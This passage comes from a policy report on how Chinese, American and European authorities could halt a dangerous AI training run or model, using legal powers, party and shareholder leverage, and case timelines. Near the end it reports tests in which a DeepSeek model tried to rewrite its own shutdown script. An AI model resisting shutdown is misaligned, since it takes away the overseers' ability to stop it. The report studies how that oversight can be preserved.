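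The penalties are out of proportion to the dangers, which suggests that lawmakers worried more about what people might read online than about what a computer system might do by itself. If poor security lets a model disable a power station, Article 61 limits the operator's fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). If a company refuses to remove prohibited content, officials can close its website or app and revoke its business licence under Article 69.

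Article 60 is much broader, allowing officials to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region to protect national security and public order, with the State Council's approval. Before the law existed, officials cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in Urumqi in July 2009. In Case C, a regional shutdown might stop a model from spreading if nobody knew which machines it was using. But it would not switch the model off, and it would cut off everyone in the region.

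Officials can also restrict what a model's customers use. Critical infrastructure operators need a security review before they buy network products that may affect national security, and officials can order them to stop using products that fail. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and told these operators on 21 May to stop buying its products. Regulators moved faster in early 2026, when they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues report that officials warned OpenClaw might delete emails and important production data after misunderstanding an instruction. Such restrictions are especially useful for models with published weights, since officials can at least tell large organisations not to run their copies.

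The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers almost any handling of data in mainland China, including to train AI models. If a company refuses to correct a security failure, or the failure causes a serious leak, officials can suspend its business. Model weights are data, so officials could use this power after weights are stolen. Article 24 also provides for a national security review of data processing that affects or may affect national security.

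### How officials stopped DiDi's growth

DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the CAC's review office announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users until the review was over. On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove DiDi's main app, stating that it had seriously broken the rules on collecting personal information. Five days later the CAC ordered the removal of 25 more of the company's apps.

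The penalty came much later, on 21 July 2022, when the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. DiDi could not register new users again until 16 January 2023, more than 18 months after the review began.

People who already had the app could book rides throughout. An identical order against a dangerous chatbot would leave existing users with access, so officials would need to suspend the service itself. But the CAC acted before making a final decision, and it presented the ban on new users as a precaution during the review rather than a penalty.

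The CAC also acted before the law clearly covered the case. When it opened the DiDi review in July 2021, the rules on cybersecurity review dealt mainly with purchases by critical infrastructure operators. It proposed a revision eight days later, and since February 2022 the rules have expressly covered data processing by online platforms. The review office can start a case itself once the Party's cyberspace commission approves. A company under review must take whatever precautions the review requires.

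This is probably the best formal power for Case A. Officials can act before any harm occurs, as long as they believe the data processing may affect national security. Most leading Chinese developers run an online service, and training a model involves processing huge amounts of data. The CAC could open a review and require the developer to pause the training run as a precaution. The developer could object that the danger comes from the model's abilities, not the data, but it would have to raise this with the officials conducting the review.

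### Emergency powers

The revised Emergency Response Law took effect on 1 November 2024. It defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that occur suddenly and cause, or may cause, serious social harm, according to LexisNexis' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). AI is not a separate category, but officials could treat a developer's loss of control as an accident and a terrorist group's use of a model as a public security incident.

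The county government acts first and reports to the level above, which takes over if the county cannot control the situation. The State Council directs the response to the most serious emergencies. If a model escaped at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, the first orders could come from officials in Horinger county, who would probably know little about AI. They would not need a vote in the local people's congress, but they would have to send its standing committee a copy of their orders.

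After an accident, Article 73 lets the government in charge restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. After a public security incident, Article 74 lets it control buildings, equipment and the supply of electricity and fuel in a particular area (Chinese text in Wei, 2024). Control over fuel would matter if a data centre had diesel generators. Governments can also requisition equipment and premises, but they must pay fair compensation. If several measures would work, they must choose the one that best protects people's rights.

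These powers suit Cases B and C much better than Case A, because both articles apply after an emergency has happened. Beforehand, governments can issue warnings and close places the emergency might endanger, but a data centre in Case A would be the source of the danger.

A company that disobeys faces an order to comply and, if the consequences are serious, administrative penalties. Officials can also suspend the business of a company that caused a major emergency by ignoring a hazard it knew about. The maximum fine for this is only 1 million yuan, so in the first hours officials would rely on the police, who can enter the building.

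If ordinary emergency measures fail, Article 103 provides for a state of emergency. The constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress declare one for the whole country or for entire provinces, and lets the State Council declare one for parts of a province. Neither has done so since the constitution gained these provisions in 2004. Wei's text leaves the extraordinary measures to other laws or to a special decision of the Standing Committee. Lawmakers could therefore authorise almost any shutdown, but they have not written the rules in advance.

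### What the four-phase framework lacks

The national emergency plan that the Party and the State Council issued in February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which discusses weapons of mass destruction and adds preventing loss of control as a principle. Neither document gives officials a new power to stop a company, and the framework is not binding, but officials could cite both to support treating a model that is out of control as an emergency.

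In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, first published in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues examined how well this planning would work. The paper follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

The authors consider China's general emergency system well established, with clear responsibilities and the ability to mobilise resources quickly. They also credit regulators with assessments before release, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The weakness is that most of these rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures.

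Developers have no duty in the prevention phase to decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, or what they would do if it acquired them, and no duty in the warning phase to test for those abilities. The paper proposes that regulators require developers to do both through a "frontier safety policy". For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It would test each new model, and if one crossed the threshold, it would have to secure the weights and restrict access.

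Voluntary efforts have not filled these gaps. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and ByteDance, promised to test models before release. But a survey cited in the paper found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, sets "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development. This is the closest thing in China to a rule for halting a training run, though no official enforces it.

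The proposal would give officials better evidence in Case A. But it would be part of the existing registration system, and a developer registers a model only when it wants to offer it to the public. Officials could therefore see the test results only after training had finished, and might never see those of an internal model. To help with a halt, the rules would have to require tests and reports during training.

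### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

Engineers in Beijing first developed the AI agent Manus. In 2025 the company behind it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December it announced that it was joining the American company Meta, for a reported price of $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, data transfers and investment.

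The order came on 27 April, 119 days after the announcement. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, which leads the review system jointly with the commerce ministry.

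The office used the Foreign Investment Law and review measures in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes three review stages of up to 15, 30 and 60 working days, the last of which officials can extend. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the acquisition had closed in December and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, although Zhou calls the acquisition "proposed".

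The decision gave no reasons, so it is unclear why Chinese law applied to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. An analysis published by Chambers suggests that officials treated Manus as a single technology project with Chinese roots, and the purchase as an indirect foreign investment in it. No official publicly found that Meta or Manus had broken the commerce ministry's other laws, so those laws remained merely possible grounds for action.

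Meta nevertheless complied, cutting its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that the company would operate independently again. Manus told users that it would delete some data from the months under Meta and that they could restore it from backups.

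The order changed who owned Manus and left its agent running, just as the British order over Newport Wafer Fab left the factory running. In an AI emergency, such an order would be useful for stopping a developer from escaping a halt by selling itself abroad. Newer outbound-investment rules make this easier because technology, intellectual property and key staff can now trigger a review even when the company being bought is not Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*.

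Officials would find it harder to use export law to stop a developer from publishing its weights. According to Chambers, the relevant entry on China's list of restricted technologies covers items such as speech recognition and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. A general-purpose model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro does not clearly fit that description.

### What a company can do in court

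A company normally has six months to sue over an ordinary administrative order, such as the suspension of a chatbot. It can ask for an administrative review first, but the CAC reviews its own orders. A court can annul an order if officials lacked evidence, applied the wrong law, failed to follow the required procedure or exceeded their powers.

Suing does not suspend the order. A court can suspend it if enforcement would cause irreparable harm and suspension would not damage the national or public interest. A developer would struggle to meet the second condition once the CAC had called its model dangerous. The court has six months to give its first judgment and can obtain an extension.

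Chinese courts cannot review some government decisions. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so Meta could not appeal in China, and Article 24 of the Data Security Law does the same for data security reviews. The Supreme People's Court also treats declaring a state of emergency as an act of state, which courts cannot examine. Officials who expect a developer to challenge a halt in court therefore have a good reason to call it a security review.

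The company's best opportunity to influence the outcome comes before the decision, when the foreign investment rules allow it to consult officials, explain why the deal is safe, change its plans or accept conditions. According to Chambers, a prohibition usually means these discussions have failed, although the Manus decision does not show whether any took place. DiDi did not go to court even over its fine, which it publicly accepted the day the CAC announced it.

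## Communist Party and shareholder control over Chinese AI companies

A Chinese AI developer might stop work before any formal order is issued. Officials can reach its managers without publishing a decision, through the Party organisation inside the company, a state shareholder's seat on the board, or a telephone call.

### Party committees

Article 18 of China's Company Law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up an organisation and to provide what it needs for its activities. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with at least three full Party members should have one, and large workplaces usually have a committee that oversees several branches. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses and decides major questions. In a private company, it should carry out Party policy, see that the company obeys the law and promote the company's healthy development, but the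 Party's constitution gives it no express authority over managers.

The Diplomat's *Politics in the Boardroom* (2019) describes committee members as senior Party members with leadership positions in the company. In 2018, for example, ByteDance's Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice-president and the editor-in-chief. A secretary who is also an executive could use that position to carry out an instruction from a higher Party body, though one who ran the personnel department would have to persuade the head of research to stop a training run.

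Research on private companies suggests that Party committees have modest everyday influence. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2020) studied a 2015 policy that required state-owned companies to write a larger role for the Party into their charters. About 10% of these companies had not done so by 2018, while some private companies made similar changes voluntarily. According to Stanford SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, these private companies often had politically connected directors or chief executives, but the connections had little effect on the content of the new provisions. It concludes that many private companies mainly wanted to signal loyalty and were not handing over control.

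The Party has since asked for more. Asia Times describes guidance from the official federation of private businesses that calls for Party leadership over personnel management and a system for detecting "abnormal behavior" among staff. It adds that outsiders can hardly tell how closely companies follow this guidance, partly because fieldwork in China has become harder. Neil Thomas, a researcher at the think tank MacroPolo, found that Party organisations were much more common in large Chinese companies than in small or foreign ones, and that their effect on strategy was unclear. Sixth Tone notes that founding families are often reluctant to set up a Party branch because they want to keep absolute control.

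All this evidence concerns ordinary corporate governance. A Party committee that mostly organises study sessions could still pass on an urgent instruction, and Party members who ignored it would risk discipline. But the committee would add little if officials could telephone the chief executive directly. Its main use in a halt might be to tell officials whether the engineers had stopped work.

### How 1% of a company can carry a veto

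A special management share, also called a golden share, is a small state shareholding with far greater rights than a stake of its size would normally carry. The rights come from an agreement with the other shareholders, usually recorded in the company's articles of association. Chinese law allows many companies to give shareholders votes out of proportion to their capital, so even if the other shareholders own 99% of the company, they can agree to let the state investor choose a director or to require its consent for certain decisions.

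The government developed golden shares to control what people read and watch. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In May 2017 the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt the golden share system, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024).

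ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary sold a 1% stake to a state company in late April 2021, and a government official, Wu Shugang, joined the subsidiary's board (South China Morning Post, *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner ByteDance*). The social network Weibo made a similar deal, which lets its state investor appoint one of three directors at a Chinese subsidiary and veto certain decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Securing Shares and Appointing Directors*. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang said the deals at ByteDance and at Sina, Weibo's parent company, gave the government vetoes over important corporate decisions and a more direct say over content.

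If the state director on a three-member board wanted to stop a training run, the other two directors could outvote them. A veto that covered spending would let the state director block a proposal to buy chips for the next run, but it would not stop a run already under way, which can continue without a new board decision. To order the engineers to stop, the state director would still need the vote of one other director.

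A state shareholding also gives influence over a company's AI only if it is in the subsidiary responsible for that AI. ByteDance launched its chatbot, Doubao, through a different company from the one in which the state bought a share. At Alibaba, a CAC investment vehicle bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao on 4 January 2023 to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The Irish Times reports that the unit's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. A state media group from Zhejiang province took 1% of a second subsidiary, which runs Youku's film and television business, and also appointed a director (Asia Fund Managers). Neither subsidiary develops Alibaba's Qwen models, which come from its cloud business.

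DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi are not publicly known to have special management shares. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) from outside investors for the first time in June 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) describes a deal that left control with the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round, which helped him keep control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). An official who wanted DeepSeek to stop would therefore have to talk to Liang.

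Ordinary state investment is much more common than golden shares. State-linked investors supplied over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). In 2025, Zhipu raised money from funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. These investors may have their own contractual rights, but they would also lose money if the company stopped work.

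### Ant Group's interview and lost listing

Officials usually choose a regulatory interview when they want a company to change course quickly. Some laws provide for these interviews. Article 44 of the Data Security Law, for example, lets officials summon a company whose data processing carries a relatively large risk and require it to correct the problem. They don't have to hold a hearing first or find that the company has broken the law. Officials can often describe what they said at an interview as administrative guidance, which Chinese courts do not review.

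The best-known case is Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay. Ant was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after the largest share sale in history, worth at least $34 billion. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators interviewed Ma and Ant's two top executives, and officials published draft rules to restrict Ant's online lending. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing the interview and the changed regulatory environment, and Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing.

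The interview led to a public decision within a day, but the political decision probably came earlier. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing. If so, the process took up to ten days from Ma's speech.

The Ant case is a weaker precedent for halting AI development than its speed suggests. Officials could stop the listing by withdrawing the exchange's consent, but a training run in China needs no permission that they could withdraw. Alipay also kept working throughout, and Ant kept lending. Officials took much longer to change Ant's business, holding further interviews in December 2020 and April 2021 and imposing a fine of 7.12 billion yuan (almost $1 billion) in July 2023.

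### What officials have told AI developers

No public evidence shows that Chinese officials have ever told a developer to abandon a frontier training run, but they have reportedly influenced how one developer trained a model. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's for the successor to its R1 model. According to the report, training on the Huawei chips repeatedly failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model, and the launch was delayed.

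The closest example for a released model (Case B) comes from China's university entrance exam in June 2025. During exam hours, Tencent and Moonshot switched off their chatbots' ability to read photographs, and Alibaba and ByteDance stopped theirs from answering questions about exam papers. Users saw a message that the function was unavailable to keep the exam fair, and they published screenshots, which are strong evidence that the companies did this. Nobody published an official instruction, so the evidence for one is only circumstantial, but it is hard to believe that four competitors chose the same hours independently. The shutdowns showed that Chinese companies can disable part of a hosted service across the country at a set time, which would be useful in an emergency.

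In September 2026 the CAC summoned seven AI developers after Anthropic accused them of secretly passing requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. The regulator then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose users' data may have reached Anthropic, and questioned staff at both. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to The Information, which relied on people with knowledge of the investigation. By 22 September the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Nobody has reported that the CAC told either company to pause a model.

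In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to three people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). In October the government publicly proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. Days later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Officials could use registration to delay the publication of a dangerous model's weights. Under the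 proposal, however, foreigners could still use controlled models through websites and apps run from China.

### Travel and foreign chips

Some leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have also needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in 2026. In September officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). Bloomberg reported both measures, citing unnamed sources, and noted that they were not a complete ban. The legal basis is clearer for citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Rules in force since 15 September let officials stop them from leaving.

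Travel limits make other instructions more effective, although they do not stop a model themselves. A founder in Beijing whose family cannot leave without permission will probably answer a summons. The limits also keep the engineers who could safely shut down a model within reach, which would matter most in Case C, where operators have lost control of an internal model.

Guidance on foreign chips works more slowly. In September 2025 the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. A year later the industry ministry reportedly asked the same two companies for their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases. ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of this report,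 which Reuters could not verify. By refusing approval, officials could delay a developer's next cluster by months, but they could not stop a training run on chips the developer already had.

### Whether Beijing can stop any company at will

Ant's experience encourages the belief that Beijing can stop any Chinese company at will. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng gave this view scholarly support in 2015, arguing that the Chinese state has similar influence over large private companies and state-owned ones. Zeng's *Corporate Governance in China* puts more weight on ownership. Chinese law lets large shareholders dominate boards and control companies, but Zeng adds that those shareholders are ultimately subject to the Party's influence. Catherine Thorbecke takes a similar view of models with published weights in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that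 Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

Other scholars see a less unified state. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described Chinese policy in the 1980s as the product of bargaining between ministries and regions, a view later called "fragmented authoritarianism". Angela Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese technology regulation swings between neglect and sudden crackdowns, because leaders depend on lower officials for information and those officials wait for signals from their superiors. If Zhang is right, a halt to AI development might come late and then go too far.

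The rules on generative AI are an example of bargaining between agencies. The CAC's draft of April 2023 covered the development of AI products for the public as well as their use. The July version, issued after six other bodies had joined the CAC, added an exclusion for development before a public release. Several of those bodies had a duty to promote industry or science, and they probably helped to remove the rule that would have been most useful in Case A, where the model is still in training.

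Local officials have their own reasons to protect a developer their city has invested in. They want to recover the investment and gain jobs and tax revenue, so they may prefer to believe the company's assurances. But state investment did not prevent the suspension of Ant's listing, even though the national social security fund was a shareholder. Local resistance probably matters more before the central leadership notices a problem than after it decides what to do.

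National leaders also want China to lead in AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security warned that AI posed six main risks, one of them to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Webster (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) notes that Xi called in July for both open-source AI and "security and controllability", and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. An official who halted a leading project on weak evidence would risk being blamed for helping the United States.

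The Chinese authorities may be hindered more by not knowing what AI companies are doing than by reluctance to intervene. The CAC's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot began with a report by the American company Anthropic, which said that Moonshot had sent about 23 million requests to Claude between May and July, and DeepSeek more than 12 million in two weeks of July. If that is correct, two of China's most prominent developers may have sent their users' data abroad on a huge scale without the regulator stopping them.

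Officials depend on developers for safety information too. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, but the company sets the thresholds and gives the approvals itself. About a week earlier, Concordia AI published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Concordia AI could run these tests because it had access to the model, but nobody outside DeepSeek could test a model still in training this way.

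Someone who believes Beijing has the power to stop a company can reply that all these objections concern whether leaders would want to use it and would know enough to do so, and that neither limits what they could do once they had decided. This answers the points about rival agencies, local investors and national ambition well. In Ant's case, four regulators and a stock exchange acted within two days, and no investor or local government prevented them.

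The reply works less well for the problem of what officials know, because they have to tell somebody to stop something in particular, and they cannot ask about an internal model they have never heard of. They could partly get around this by summoning every major developer at once, as the CAC did in September, and telling them all to pause. All seven might then report that they had complied, but officials would need engineers inside the data centres to check.

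## How fast each government could stop a project

To stop a project, officials must notice the danger, decide to act, issue a valid order and deliver it to someone who can carry it out. That person must comply, and the order must survive any court challenge while the danger lasts. The law sets time limits for only some of these stages. A British health and safety inspector's notice can take effect at once, but the inspector might need a week to find an expert who can explain what the model is doing.

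### The American order on Fable 5

The best-documented fast halt of an AI model happened in the United States. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive told the US treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Senior officials then discussed what to do for about 24 hours (NDTV, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*).

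At 1 p.m. on Friday, the US government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related Mythos model, a source told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). British peers later discussed this 90-minute deadline, but it was informal and Anthropic did not meet it. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., around four and a half hours after the order and roughly a day after Amazon's warning.

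The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, has said that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had often sent similar letters about chip exports, so its officials knew the procedure.

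The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals.

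An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Three days later the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access to Fable returned the next day. This was an easy example of Case B because Anthropic had not published the weights.

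### The powers compared

In the table, "yes" means a power fits the case fairly well, and "maybe" means it would need special facts or a disputed reading of the law. The case columns and the obstacles are estimates, the shortest times come from the law, and the fastest uses come from past cases. "None set" means the law requires no waiting period, so officials could act as soon as they had decided and prepared the order.

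| Power | Case A (estimate) | Case B (estimate) | Case C (estimate) | Shortest time (law) | Fastest use (precedent) | Main obstacle (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act request to a model provider | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | None set if urgent; otherwise 10 working days | None known | Provider can refuse and risk a fine |
| EU: interim measure against a model | No | Yes | No | None set | None known | Needs an apparent breach |
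| EU: order against an AI system | No | Maybe | Maybe | None set if urgent | None known | Most high-risk rules do not apply yet |
| EU: Article 122 regulation | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | None set | 9 days, Russian assets | Measure must be economic |
| EU: internal market emergency mode | No | No | No | None set | None known | Exists to keep trade moving |
| EU: sanctions | No | Maybe | No | None set | 5 days, RT | All governments must agree |
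| EU states: data protection order | Maybe | Yes | No | None set if urgent | 2 days, DeepSeek | Covers only personal data |
| France: prefect's order | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | None set | Strikes, 2010 and 2022 | Danger must be urgent |
| France: defence code requisition | Yes | Maybe | Yes | None set | None known under 2023 rules | State must justify leaving chips idle |
| France: state of emergency | No | No | No | None set | Same night, 2015 | Mainly covers people and crowds |
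| France: exceptional circumstances | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | None set | TikTok block, 2024 | Lasts only until a milder measure is available |
| France: Article 16 | No | Maybe | Maybe | Consultation first | Used once, 1961 | Institutions must have stopped working properly |
| Germany: police order | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | None set | None known against AI | Needs a concrete danger |
| Germany: foreign trade order | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | None set | 3 days, Gazprom Germania | Needs foreign dealings |
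| Germany: economic and energy security laws | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Bundestag vote for most defence powers | Rosneft's subsidiary, 2022 | Needs a defence purpose or energy problem |
| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | None set | 12 days, Nexperia | Exists to keep goods available |
| UK: emergency regulations | Maybe | Yes | Yes | None set | Never used | Emergency must at least be about to occur |
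| UK: National Security and Investment Act | Maybe | Maybe | No | None set for an interim order | Final orders average about 5 months | Needs a trigger event |
| UK: health and safety notice | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | None set | None known against AI | Needs a risk of serious injury |
| UK: urgent data protection notice | Maybe | Maybe | No | 24 hours | None known against AI | Developer can remove the data and resume |
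| UK: Online Safety Act court order | No | Maybe | No | None set | None known against AI | Act does not cover many chatbots |
| UK: export control letter | No | Maybe | No | None set | None known against AI | Stops transfers, not training |
| UK: electricity or telecoms direction | No | Maybe | Maybe | Consultation first for electricity | None known against AI | Narrow purposes and backup generators |
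| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Not in force | Not in force | Needs a compromised or threatened system |
| China: suspension of a public service | No | Yes | No | 7 working days' notice if the company demands a hearing | No timing known | Excludes unreleased models |
| China: cybersecurity review | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | None set | 2 days after DiDi's listing | Danger must involve data or networks |
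| China: network and data security orders | No | Maybe | Yes | None set | None known against AI | Needs an incident or security failure |
| China: Emergency Response Law | No | Yes | Yes | None set | None known against AI | Main powers apply after an emergency starts |
| China: foreign investment review | No | No | No | None set | 119 days, Manus | Changes the owner, not the model |
| China: regulatory interview | Yes | Yes | Maybe | None set | 1 day, Ant Group | Officials must check compliance |
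| China: Party committee or state shareholder | Maybe | Maybe | No | None set | None known against AI | Little direct authority over managers |

All three governments have powers they could use on the day they decide to act. Most differences in speed would therefore come from how long officials took to decide and to find a law that authorized the action.

### A Monday in Paris, London and Beijing

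Suppose that at 09:00 on a Monday, officials receive credible evidence that a training run will produce an uncontrollable model within ten days. They have until 09:00 on Thursday of the following week to stop it. The developer is a domestic company, and its chips are at a known site in the country. All times below are estimates, except those from past cases.

Stopping a project would be much harder after the deadline, because a finished model needs only a few chips to run (*The Closing Window*, 2026). Before the deadline, officials can deal with one large site, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system confined to data centres as fairly simple.

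Officials in Paris would probably spend Monday checking the evidence and asking Mistral to pause. One of Mistral's main customers is a French state institution, so the company might agree by that evening. If it refused, the local prefect could order a halt on Tuesday, though a court might ask whether a danger nine days away was urgent enough. A more cautious government would wait for Wednesday's usual cabinet meeting and requisition the chips by decree. Police and engineers could then enter the site on Wednesday afternoon, about 54 hours after the warning. If Mistral sued that evening, an urgent ruling could come by Friday.

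The EU would contribute little to the first order. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but the model in this scenario is not on the market. If the Commission proposed an Article 122 regulation on Tuesday morning and the Council matched its nine-day record, the Council would adopt the ban on Thursday of the following week, just as the run finished.

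In the UK, the AI Security Institute could help check the evidence on Monday while ministers telephoned the developer. If the developer refused to pause, emergency regulations would be the best option, but the developer would argue that the ten days left in the run gave ministers time to ask Parliament for a new law. The Coronavirus Act took seven days to pass, so a bill introduced on Tuesday could become law by the following Monday. Ministers could reply that this would leave only three days to spare, and that the run might finish early.

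A minister could probably sign the regulations on Tuesday evening or Wednesday morning, and engineers could disconnect the machines a few hours later, roughly 36 to 54 hours after the warning. If the minister presented the regulations to Parliament on Wednesday, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of the following Tuesday. These steps would not stop a Google DeepMind run on chips abroad.

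In Beijing, officials could summon the founder on Monday afternoon and demand a pause that night. The run might stop within 12 to 24 hours, and the CAC could open a cybersecurity review afterwards to give the halt a formal basis. Officials would still have to send engineers to the site, perhaps on Tuesday, to check that the run had stopped.

The estimate for China depends on senior leaders agreeing on Monday, because junior officials might not dare to act without them. Regulators summoned Jack Ma nine days after his speech. At that pace, the founder would receive a summons on the Wednesday before the run finished, leaving less than a day to stop it. China could be the fastest of the three governments or only just meet the deadline, depending on who first received the evidence.

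### What a fast order can get wrong

The Fable order cut off Americans too, so it affected far more people than its stated target. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that users in allied countries had no warning.

The evidence behind the order may also have been weak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the software vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's tests, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Kessler insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. But the government did not publish a specific finding, so outsiders could not check whether the order had removed a dangerous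 ability or just one of many models that had it.

It was also unclear how the government would correct a mistake. On 18 June, members of Congress asked who could restore access and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls.

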